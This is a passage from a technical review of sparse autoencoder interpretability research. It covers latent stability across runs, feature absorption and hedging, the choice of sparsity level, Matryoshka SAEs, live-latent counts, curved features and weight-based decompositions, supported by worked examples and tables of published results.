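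However, the unstable directions spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a space that large, so finding the same space again is much weaker evidence than finding the same latent.

The stable latents are better candidates for a canonical set. To collect them, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started new dictionaries of 16,384 latents from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. But a stable latent can still combine simpler features. If blue squares are common in the data, the sparsity penalty will favor a "blue square" latent in every run.

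### Agreement and the amount of training data

The amount of training text also affects which latents a dictionary learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same and used Paulo and Belrose's test for shared latents.

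| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, ReLU | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. With either design, the reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million tokens, although most latents still had no strict match. Scores for automatic explanations also didn't rise consistently with more data. A researcher could therefore stop training when the usual measures level off and still have latents that more data would replace.

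Agreement in this experiment may be higher than it would be between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random weights. Shared starting weights can create agreement that training didn't produce. Shi and colleagues describe a design that appeared stable because every run started from the same point, and the makers of Gemma Scope told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for the whole collection.

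Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed share of the data will approach the one trained on all of it as the total grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that there is only one, apart from the order of the latents. If several different dictionaries have equally low loss, more data won't determine which one training finds. Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries for Pythia-160M on the same 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as the references here, and the two still shared only 42% of their latents.

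## How dictionary size changes when a latent fires

A latent's counterpart in a larger dictionary can fire on fewer inputs even when the same name seems to fit both. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on simple children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fires on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". A dictionary of 1,000 latents has a close counterpart that doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own latents. Someone who read only the texts that activate each latent could easily call both "female words".

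Researchers call this absorption, because the latent for "Lily" has absorbed the general latent's share of the reconstruction on that word. In ordinary feature splitting, narrower latents replace the broad one, and a researcher can usually recognize them. For example, one Gemma Scope dictionary has one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". In absorption, the broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some words that fit its name.

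### The word "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues introduced the term "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and studied it with spelling, where the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe on these activations for each letter, then looked in each Gemma Scope SAE for the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's direction.

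In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at layer 3, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S" and detects such words with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", even though the S probe detects the first letter in that activation and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

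To find which latent the spelling depended on, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero and measured the model's preference for the correct letter, meaning that letter's logit minus the average logit of the other 25. On "short", zeroing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than zeroing any other latent. To test whether this was only because the model had lost the information about which word it was spelling, they removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lies along the S probe and zeroed what was left. This had no significant effect, so the model was relying on the "starts with S" part of a latent that would naturally be named "short".

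Chanin and colleagues point out that such exceptions matter most when someone needs a latent to fire on every case of something, such as deceptive behavior. A researcher can list the words that a spelling latent should have fired on, but usually can't make such a list for deception.

### Why the training loss favors absorption

A small example is enough to show why training would produce such a latent. Let g be the direction of the general feature, "starts with S", and s the direction of the specific feature, "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the activation is g, g + s or zero. The SAE has one latent for each feature, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

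| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | g − δs | g |
| Specific | s | s + δg |

With a ReLU and no constants, the input g gives activities of 1 and 0, which rebuild it exactly. The input g + s gives activities of 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s.

This is also exact, whatever the value of δ. Only the sparsity penalty changes. Suppose both features occur together with probability 0.2 and the general one occurs alone with probability 0.3. The expected L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

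0.2 × (2 − δ) + 0.3.

It falls from 0.7 without absorption to 0.5 at δ = 1, where the general latent is silent whenever "short" occurs.

In this version, which follows the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the specific latent's decoder direction grows longer than 1. If researchers hold its length at 1, as they usually do with an L1 penalty, the latent's activity must rise to √(1 + δ²), and the penalty at δ = 1 is 0.2 × √2 + 0.3, or about 0.58. This reduction is smaller, but no exact reconstruction could have a lower penalty, because the activities must sum to at least the length of the activation, which also averages about 0.58 here. Partial absorption does not reduce a penalty that counts active latents, as in JumpReLU, because both latents still fire, but full absorption lowers the average count from 0.7 to 0.5.

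The derivation doesn't prove that training will find this solution, or that features in a language model are nested this neatly and always equally strong. It also assumes that "short" and "starts with S" are separate features. If the network had a single feature for "short" in the direction g + s, the general latent wouldn't be wrong to stay inactive on that word. The experiment on "short" is evidence against this, because the model spelled the word using the same direction that the probe had found on S words in general. The derivation has two latents throughout, so it doesn't include dictionary size, but size matters because a small dictionary may have no latent for "short" that could absorb the "starts with S" feature.

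Chanin and colleagues used artificial data to test whether training produces absorption. They trained an SAE with four latents on four features, and it recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only with a more general one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution. Varying the general feature's strength made the absorption partial. The general latent's activity was 1.00 when its feature occurred alone and 0.22 when the specific feature was also present, falling to zero if the general feature was a little weaker than usual. Absorption also occurred without perfect nesting. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent's activity still dropped to 0.67 when both features were present.

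### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first collect the latents for a letter. They add another latent to the set if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that ordinary splitting doesn't count as absorption. They then find words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. For each such word, they estimate the effect of zeroing every active latent. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second-largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

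"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, rates were higher in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents than in those of about 16,000, and higher at low L0. Both trends fit the derivation, since a larger dictionary has more latents for specific features and stricter sparsity increases the benefit of keeping a latent off. Rates showed no obvious pattern by layer. The detection method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

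The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at examples, and the threshold for similarity with the probe, 0.025, is very low. About one in nine random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would exceed it. The count therefore depends almost entirely on the effect of zeroing a latent, without the extra step that settled the case of "short". Some latents may count as absorbing the letter when the model needs them only to recognize the word. Other choices lower the rate, because a word doesn't count if the general latent fires weakly or if two latents share the absorption. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues think their rate is probably too low. Nobody has measured which error is larger, so comparisons between SAEs are more reliable than the rates themselves.

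The rates also come from a single spelling task, and they depend on labels the researchers chose, as does any test that uses a probe as its standard. First letters are an extreme case of nesting because any latent for a particular word could absorb the feature for its first letter. The "female words" latent is an example of absorption outside spelling, but one example isn't enough to estimate how common it is there.

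*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) revised the measure to include partial absorption and absorption by several latents, and to work at every layer. The revised measure still uses first letters.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

Using a smaller dictionary to try to avoid absorption can cause a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, a single latent can lower the reconstruction error by mixing them.

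The numbers from the last example show this well. Suppose the SAE has only one latent, and again g occurs alone with probability 0.3 and with s with probability 0.2. A latent with direction g rebuilds the first input exactly but leaves an error of 1 on the second, so the average error is 0.2. The best single direction is

(2g + s)/√5.

It leaves an error of 0.2 on each of the two inputs, so the average falls by half, to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.1. But the latent for "starts with S" now has some of "short" mixed into it. Counting active latents wouldn't discourage this, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as the pure one.

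Hedging can also happen when features aren't nested. If two features tend to occur together, the latent for one includes part of the other and may fire when only the other is present. In the artificial data of *Feature Hedging*, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. Steering with such a latent would push the model away from a feature unrelated to the latent's name.

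| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Which features have a latent | both | only one |
| Cause | sparsity penalty | reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | one nested in the other | any correlation |
| Effect on the latent | silent on inputs that fit its name | carries part of another feature |
| Gets worse in | larger dictionaries | smaller dictionaries |

Hedging is harder to measure in a language model because the true features are unknown. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it further, along with a copy that had no extra latents. If an old latent carried part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured hedging as the shift of the old directions along the new ones, minus the shift along 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, they tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536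 latents. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it did not reach zero at any size.

In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to stylesheets, the files that set a web page's appearance. The old latent that lost most of the new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in such links. It seems to have been a general latent that no longer covers a specific case. But the measure doesn't show whether the earlier mixture was a fault. On the realist view, latents in a small dictionary are supposed to cover several related features at once, and they would also shift when one of those features got its own latent.

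### When the sparsity level is wrong

L0, like dictionary size, can cause latents to mix features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that most public SAEs are below it. They created data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents at an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. Only the SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent mixed features.

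The cause is again the reconstruction error. If the SAE can use only one latent on the input g + s, a correct dictionary with latents for g and s leaves an error of 1, while a dictionary with a latent along g + s leaves none. In the data with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE that had learned mixtures. In a smaller test with five features, they started training from the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, and training moved the SAE away from that dictionary. They also prove that below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error.

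This result undermines the usual way of comparing SAE designs, by how well they reconstruct activations at equal L0. A method that found the true features would lose that comparison whenever L0 was too low. Better reconstruction may still be a good sign, but it can't be the only standard.

Nobody knows the true L0 in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect indicator, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. This average rises when many latents contain parts of the same features, because their directions overlap more. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Probes restricted to a few latents also did best at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs, including those for much larger models, have an L0 below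 100.

The sign is more useful for ruling out a low L0 than for finding the right one. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average was nearly flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750, some latents in this model seemed cleaner than before and others more mixed, so a single value may not suit them all. The best range was also different in the earlier spelling tests, where the single best latent for each letter was most accurate at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. At lower values these latents missed many words, and at higher values they fired on words that start with other letters. The two studies used different SAEs and tasks, so the best L0 may depend on what the researcher is trying to detect.

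The effects of L0 are also hard to separate from those of dictionary size, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found with their broad letter latents. Some of the damage that researchers attribute to large dictionaries may come from keeping L0 low as the dictionaries grow.

### Training several sizes at once

Since large dictionaries suffer from absorption and small ones from hedging, one might try to combine them. Bussmann and colleagues do this with a design they call the Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. It is a single SAE whose latents have a fixed order, and the first few thousand must be able to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Their main version has 65,536 latents and five nested sizes:

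L = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₄₃₃₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₀₇₂₀‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Here x̂₂₀₄₈ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents only, and so on. A BatchTopK rule sets the sparsity, so the loss needs no penalty for it. (There is also a small extra term to revive dead latents.)

If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not, absorption becomes expensive. When the general latent goes silent on "short", the inner dictionary has nothing to replace it with. The running example shows the size of the effect, with one latent in the inner dictionary and two in the full one:

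| Dictionary | Error with one latent | Error with both | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed: first latent silent on "short" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Correct: latents for g and s | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Hedged: first latent along 2g + s, second along 2s − g | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The correct dictionary now beats the absorbed one by a wide margin. But the hedged dictionary beats both, because the inner dictionary is a very small SAE, and small SAEs tend to hedge. *Feature Hedging* makes the general objection that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging.

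On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE of the same size. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Automated interpretability scores were about the same for both. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions got slightly worse with the Matryoshka SAE than with the ordinary one at low L0, but were about equally affected at high L0.

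The loss directly penalizes the gaps that the test counts, which makes the fall from 0.49 to 0.05 less surprising. The fall also doesn't show that the network arranges its own features from general to specific. The researcher chooses the nested sizes, and training then puts whatever reduces the error most into the first group, whether or not the network has such an order. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the hierarchy in artificial data that had one, but this doesn't show what it would do where there is none. Its latents work better on several tests unrelated to spelling, which could be enough for a pragmatist to accept the imposed order, but a realist would want separate evidence that the network uses the general latents.

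Chanin and colleagues tried to balance absorption and hedging by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In artificial data with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the two errors nearly cancel out. For Gemma 2 2B, they used five nested sizes and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger size. This did better than equal weights on several tests but not all. They also found cases where no single weight removes both errors. In a real language model, researchers have to choose the weight without knowing the true features.

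*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same latents will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

### Scores that improve with size and scores that get worse

SAEBench lets researchers compare dictionary sizes on more than spelling. It scores over 200 SAEs on eight measures. The SAEs cover seven designs, have about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and were trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Some of the measures test whether an SAE keeps different concepts apart. In one, a classifier learns to recognize professions from biased examples in which, for example, nurses are always women. Researchers then zero the latents for gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions. In another, they try to make the model place Paris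 in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but Bussmann and colleagues, citing SAEBench, write that these dictionaries often do worse on practical tasks. In their own comparison of the same three sizes, averaged over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all measures as they grew, while other designs often got worse. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs' advantage in keeping concepts apart grows with dictionary size. The two results aren't independent, because the studies share two authors and Bussmann and colleagues took their ordinary SAEs from the SAEBench collection.

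Small differences between sizes may also be noise, since Chanin's audit found that even the better SAEBench measures are less reliable than researchers had assumed. But absorption should cause scores to decline as ordinary SAEs get larger. If a "nurse" latent has absorbed part of "female", the classifier can still use that part after the gender latents are zeroed. Reconstruction improves with size, so a researcher who judged these dictionaries by reconstruction alone would pick the largest one and miss the decline.

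## Whether any dictionary size gives the number of features

Large and small dictionaries each have faults, but a researcher might still hope that one size matches the number of features in the network. Nobody knows that number for any language model, but after training she can count the live latents, those that fire on at least some data. Many latents in a dictionary may never fire, so the live count seems to be a better estimate of the number of features than the dictionary size.

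### Live latents and dead ones

In the early large dictionaries, the number of live latents could be far smaller than the dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues' dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were live. The largest dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also from 2024, had 16 million latents for GPT-4, and only 7% were dead, which leaves about 15 million live ones.

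The two teams trained their SAEs differently, so their results don't show that GPT-4 has more features than Claude 3 Sonnet. A dead latent, one that is inactive on every input, has no effect on the reconstruction, and a small change to its weights usually leaves it inactive, so ordinary training can't improve it. Dead latents may therefore be there because training got stuck, even if the network had more features to find. The OpenAI team adjusted its training to prevent this.

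A large number of live latents doesn't show that a dictionary is complete either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the OpenAI team replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstructions. The model then predicted text only about as well as a version trained with 10% of the computation. Live latents can also duplicate one another. Many of Gemma Scope's 30 million probably do, because several of its SAEs can each have a latent for the same property.

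The number of live latents also depends on which text is used and how much of it. Many of the latents that Paulo and colleagues found inactive on general web text fired on text closer to the SAE's training data. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not firing at all in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Knowing everything about the training data wouldn't settle the number of features in the network. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator on pictures of simple shapes. The circles in the training data varied in exactly six ways (three color channels, size and two coordinates), but the researchers estimated that the generator's output depended on eight directions in its input. Shifting the input along the two extra directions changed the pictures six to nine times as much as random shifts of the same length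 did. The generator had apparently learned to respond to two directions that corresponded to nothing in the data. The study counted directions, not SAE latents, but a language model's features could likewise outnumber the properties of its training text.

### Whether the live count levels off

If a network has a fixed number of features and each gets one latent, the number of live latents should stop rising once the dictionary is large enough. Skierś and colleagues varied the dictionary size for SDXL, a full-sized diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture that fits a prompt.

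Their SAEs reconstructed gradients instead of activations. To get the gradients, the researchers generated many pictures from one prompt about a monster, took pairs of pictures, and computed how the vector for the word "monster" would have to change to make one picture more like the other. They trained the SAEs on 50,000 gradients, with 32 latents active on each, and counted a latent as live if it was active on at least one gradient.

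| Dictionary size | Live latents | Share live | Rise in live count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% | |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% | 49% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% | 41% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% | 42% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% | 45% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% | 41% |

Skierś and colleagues correctly conclude that most of the added capacity goes unused, but the number of live latents doesn't level off. It rises by 41% to 49% each time the dictionary doubles in size, so it grows roughly as the square root of dictionary size, which would rise by 41%. If this pattern continued, live latents would make up an ever smaller share of the dictionary, but their number would never reach a limit. A dictionary of 131,072 latents would have about 13,000 live ones.

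The added live latents are also more specialized. Each of the 50,000 gradients activates 32 latents, for a total of 1.6 million activations. That averages about 1,070 per live latent in the smallest dictionary and 173 in the largest. A stricter definition of "live", such as firing on at least 100 gradients, would lower the counts of live latents and perhaps flatten the curve.

This is one experiment on one word, and gradients may behave differently from a language model's activations. But it shows that a falling share of live latents is not evidence that a dictionary includes every feature.

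### Why splitting can continue without new features

The artificial data with two clouds of points, which Shi and colleagues cite, help to explain how the live count can keep rising. They come from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Each activation is

x = ±μ + noise,

where μ is a vector of length 2, the sign is a coin toss, and the noise is random in all 100 dimensions with variance 1 in each. The ideal dictionary has one latent along μ and another along −μ. The two clouds are far enough apart that the sign can be read correctly more than 95% of the time.

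The sizes of the two parts explain why this dictionary does worse than one with 1,000 latents. The average squared length of x is 4 + 100 = 104. Two latents along the line through μ can account for at most the variance on that line, which is 4 + 1 = 5, or less than 5% of the total. The other 99 units are noise. In a dictionary with many latents pointing in different directions, some will happen to point roughly the same way as the noise in a given activation and can remove part of that error. The loss has no term that distinguishes noise from features.

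More data doesn't change this. Makelov and colleagues drew the 1,000 directions from the same distribution, without fitting them to any training set, and estimated the loss on unlimited data. Large SAEs that they trained on the two clouds in the ordinary way also ended up with many active latents.

Something similar to the example with two clouds of noise happened with real activations from GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "Anna and Tom left, and Tom handed the keys to", where the model should continue with "Anna". They trained SAEs on one attention head's query vector, which holds both names and the order in which they first appear. The SAEs spread the order, a yes-or-no property, over ten or more latents. SAEs with different random seeds or training sets split it in ways more alike than chance would produce, so the splitting isn't only an accident of one run.

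The same vector also contains names that the SAEs mostly missed. At the sparsity penalty that worked best, increasing the dictionary from 1,024 to 8,192 latents raised the share of recipients' names (like "Anna") with a reasonably good latent of their own from 81% to 85%. For the repeated names (like "Tom"), the share rose only from 5% to 10%, although removing either kind of name clearly affects the model's output. The repeated names have slightly shorter vectors. When the researchers artificially weakened the recipients' names, the SAEs found more of the repeated ones, so the stronger property seems to keep the SAEs from finding the weaker one. On this vector, counting latents would overstate the number of features for word order and understate it for names, and making the dictionary eight times larger did not correct either error.

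### Counting rays instead of features

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out which solutions the L1 penalty favors when dictionary size is not limited. The theory leaves out the encoder, so each latent can have whatever activity is best on each input. With enough latents, one of the best solutions gives every training activation its own latent, as in the earlier argument against an unlimited dictionary.

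Fewer latents can be enough if the data are simple. Activations on the same line outward from the decoder's constant, c, differ only in strength, so one latent can represent them all. Dorrell calls such a line a ray. The number of latents needed is therefore the number of rays, ignoring activations so close to c that the penalty for representing them would exceed the gain. In one test, the data formed a cross in a plane, and the trained dictionary used only four of its 30 latents, one for each arm.

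In that case the live count levels off at a sensible number. In the theory, however, that number is a count of rays, and a combination of features is a different ray from any of its parts. In the earlier example of three colors and three shapes, with c at zero, the nine pictures lie on nine rays if every color and shape has the same strength, although there are only six features. If each color and each shape can have a strength of 1, 2 or 3, the ratio of color strength to shape strength can take seven values (1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 1, 3/2, 2 and 3), so the nine pairs give 63 rays. If the strengths vary continuously, there is no limit to the number of rays.

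The theory also gives a test for whether another latent would help. Suppose the dictionary leaves an error of length e on one activation. Add a latent that points along the error and fires on that activation alone, with activity f. The loss there is

(e − f)² + λf.

For very small f, this is lower than before only if e is greater than λ/2. So a dictionary is large enough for this loss only when no activation has an error longer than λ/2. That size depends on the researcher's choice of λ as well as on the network.

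Real training results are far from these optima. The largest dictionary for "monster" had 65,536 latents for 50,000 gradients, enough to give each gradient its own, but 86% of the latents never fired. Those SAEs had no L1 penalty, so the loss didn't favor using one latent over using 32. An ordinary encoder also has to recognize each input with a single linear rule, a restriction absent from Dorrell's theory. The theory explains why minimizing the loss doesn't determine the number of features, but it can't be used to predict how many latents will be live in practice.

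### Curved features

The number of latents is even harder to interpret if a single feature is a curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differ only in an age, a temperature, a day of the week or a color. The activations form smooth curves and surfaces. The model seems to use this structure, because gradually moving an activation from the middle of the "Wednesday" group to the middle of the "Thursday" group gradually changes the probabilities of the model's answers.

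An SAE can represent such a curve in two ways. A small, fixed group of latents can span the space that contains the curve, with their activations changing along it. Or many latents can each cover a short stretch of the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling.

A circle of radius 1 in a plane shows how the two compare. Four latents, pointing in the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes, rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. Now place n latents evenly around the circle instead, and let only the nearest one fire, at whatever activity fits best. The average squared error is

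1/2 − n·sin(2π/n)/(4π),

which is 0.064 for 7 latents, 0.017 for 14 and 0.004 for 28. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, but some error always remains for further latents to remove.

The L1 penalty favors tiling. The total activity averages 4/π, or about 1.27, with four latents and just under 1 with 28. The 28 latents therefore have the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.015, even though their reconstruction isn't exact. A researcher who found them would have 28 live latents for one circle, probably all with reasonable names.

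In practice, Bhalla and colleagues find mixtures of the two arrangements, which they call dilution. Some latents respond to a narrow range of values, others to a broad one, and several overlap. The researchers also made artificial data by adding points from known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions, and trained dictionaries of 512 latents on it at different sparsity levels. The dictionaries came closest to using a compact group of latents for each shape when about four latents were active on each input. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and many redundant latents fired at once when more were active. So even at a fixed dictionary size, the number of latents used for a shape depends on the sparsity level.

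One could count groups of latents instead of single latents. Bhalla and colleagues use a statistical model from the physics of magnets to find latents that fire together, or avoid firing together, more often than chance. Two latents that cover neighboring parts of a circle may rarely fire on the same input, so a method that looked only for latents that fire together could miss their connection. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes. On language models, they consider the method unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things, though they know of no better option. The number of groups would also depend on how strong a connection must be for two latents to be grouped.

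### How the error falls with size

If the live count doesn't settle on a number, the reconstruction error might. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to the share of the variance in the activations that SAEs of different sizes leave unexplained:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × M^(−0.317),

where M is the dictionary size. For 16,384 latents, the second term is 0.125 and the total is about 0.31. For 131,072, the second term is 0.065 and the total is about 0.25. Making the dictionary eight times as large thus removes about a fifth of the error.

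The constant, 0.186, is the curve's value for an infinitely large dictionary, which nobody can train, so it doesn't establish that SAEs can never explain more than about 81% of the variance. The formula predicts an error of about 0.22 for a dictionary of a million latents, and it would take about 47 million latents to come within 0.01 of the constant.

A different formula shows how uncertain the constant can be. The curve

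0.85 × M^(−0.104)

gives the same values at 16,384 and 131,072 latents and differs from the first curve by only about 0.003 at the sizes in between. It has no constant, so it falls to zero. At 34 million latents, the first formula gives an error of 0.20 and the second gives 0.14. Measurements at larger sizes would help to choose between such formulas, but would still leave most of the curve to extrapolation.

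The constant 0.186 also may not be a true limit, because a dictionary with one latent for every training activation would have no error on the training data. It may still be a good guide at the dictionary sizes researchers can train. Even then, they could use it to estimate how much variance their SAEs miss, but not how many features are in the missing part.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

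The live count might level off if a method divided up something other than activations. Bushnaq and colleagues divide up a network's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. They compare the result with transcoders, the SAE variant that predicts a layer's output.

They write each weight matrix as a sum,

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. On an input x, the first piece contributes (v₁·x)u₁, so it reads the input along v₁ and writes to the output along u₁. A separate small network estimates how much each piece matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training keeps these estimates low while requiring that the model's output stay nearly the same when the unimportant pieces are turned down or removed in any combination. To enforce this, it also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

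Bushnaq and colleagues applied the weight method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, and 9,972 were live at the end. Each layer used between 848 and 3,709 of its 9,728 available components, and about 205 components mattered for an average token. When they varied the number of components available, the live count for transcoders rose with dictionary size, while the count for the weight method stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders replace only the feed-forward layers, so this comparison may leave out the attention weights that the total of 9,972 includes.

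The days of the week show why weights are harder to split. Suppose the seven days form a circle in a plane, and a weight matrix reads from that plane. A transcoder can have one latent for each day, because each latent can have a threshold that keeps it inactive on the other six. A piece of a weight matrix has no threshold, so its contribution depends on v·x, where v is the direction it reads and x is the activation. If later layers don't mask that contribution, the piece for Monday can be removed on the other six days without changing the output only if v·x is zero on all six. No direction in the plane is perpendicular to all six days, so v would have to be perpendicular to the whole plane. Then v·x would be zero on Monday too, and the piece would do nothing.

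The output must also stay nearly the same when any combination of the pieces judged unnecessary is removed. Otherwise, two pieces with large effects that cancel each other could both look unnecessary if they were only removed together. A matrix can still be split when its inputs have enough dimensions of their own. If Monday and Tuesday activated separate dimensions, a matrix that used both could be divided into a piece for each.

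This network doesn't necessarily have about 7,000 mechanisms, even though the count is stable, as a realist would hope. The training loss penalizes pieces that matter often, which encourages the method to break them up, and the researchers aren't confident that they chose the best form for this penalty. Weighting the penalty differently could change the stable count. A single mechanism may also need several pieces, since each piece belongs to only one matrix.

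The decomposition is also imperfect. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces moved the model's predictions away from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference, while a 160-step search moved them by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but the result shows that many of these pieces can matter in the right combination. They tested one small model, so nobody knows yet whether the count would be as stable in a large one.

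### Ways of choosing a size

A researcher still has to choose a dictionary size, and the largest dictionary she can train usually does best on reconstruction, but not always. He et al. replaced the outputs of attention layers in Qwen3-1.7B with reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. At equal L0, the results varied more from layer to layer with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents than with dictionaries of about 16,000. In one early attention layer, the larger dictionary also explained unusually little of the variance. He et al. suspect splitting and absorption, but note that larger dictionaries may also be harder to train.

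Choosing by the share of dead latents tends to favor smaller dictionaries instead. Skierś and colleagues chose an expansion factor of 1, which gives the dictionary as many latents as the input has entries, because it was the most efficient size they tried. In their results, the share of live latents falls with each increase in dictionary size, so maximizing that share selects the smallest size tested, and a factor of 1/2 might have looked even better. Maximizing the number of live latents would have selected the largest size.

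Ahmed, Mohammed and Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, trained SAEs with an average of 32 active latents on networks that outline tumors and other structures in brain scans. They compared expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. The smallest gave broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the largest split latents more finely but left many more of them dead. They chose 16 because it seemed the best compromise between reconstruction, live latents and interpretability.

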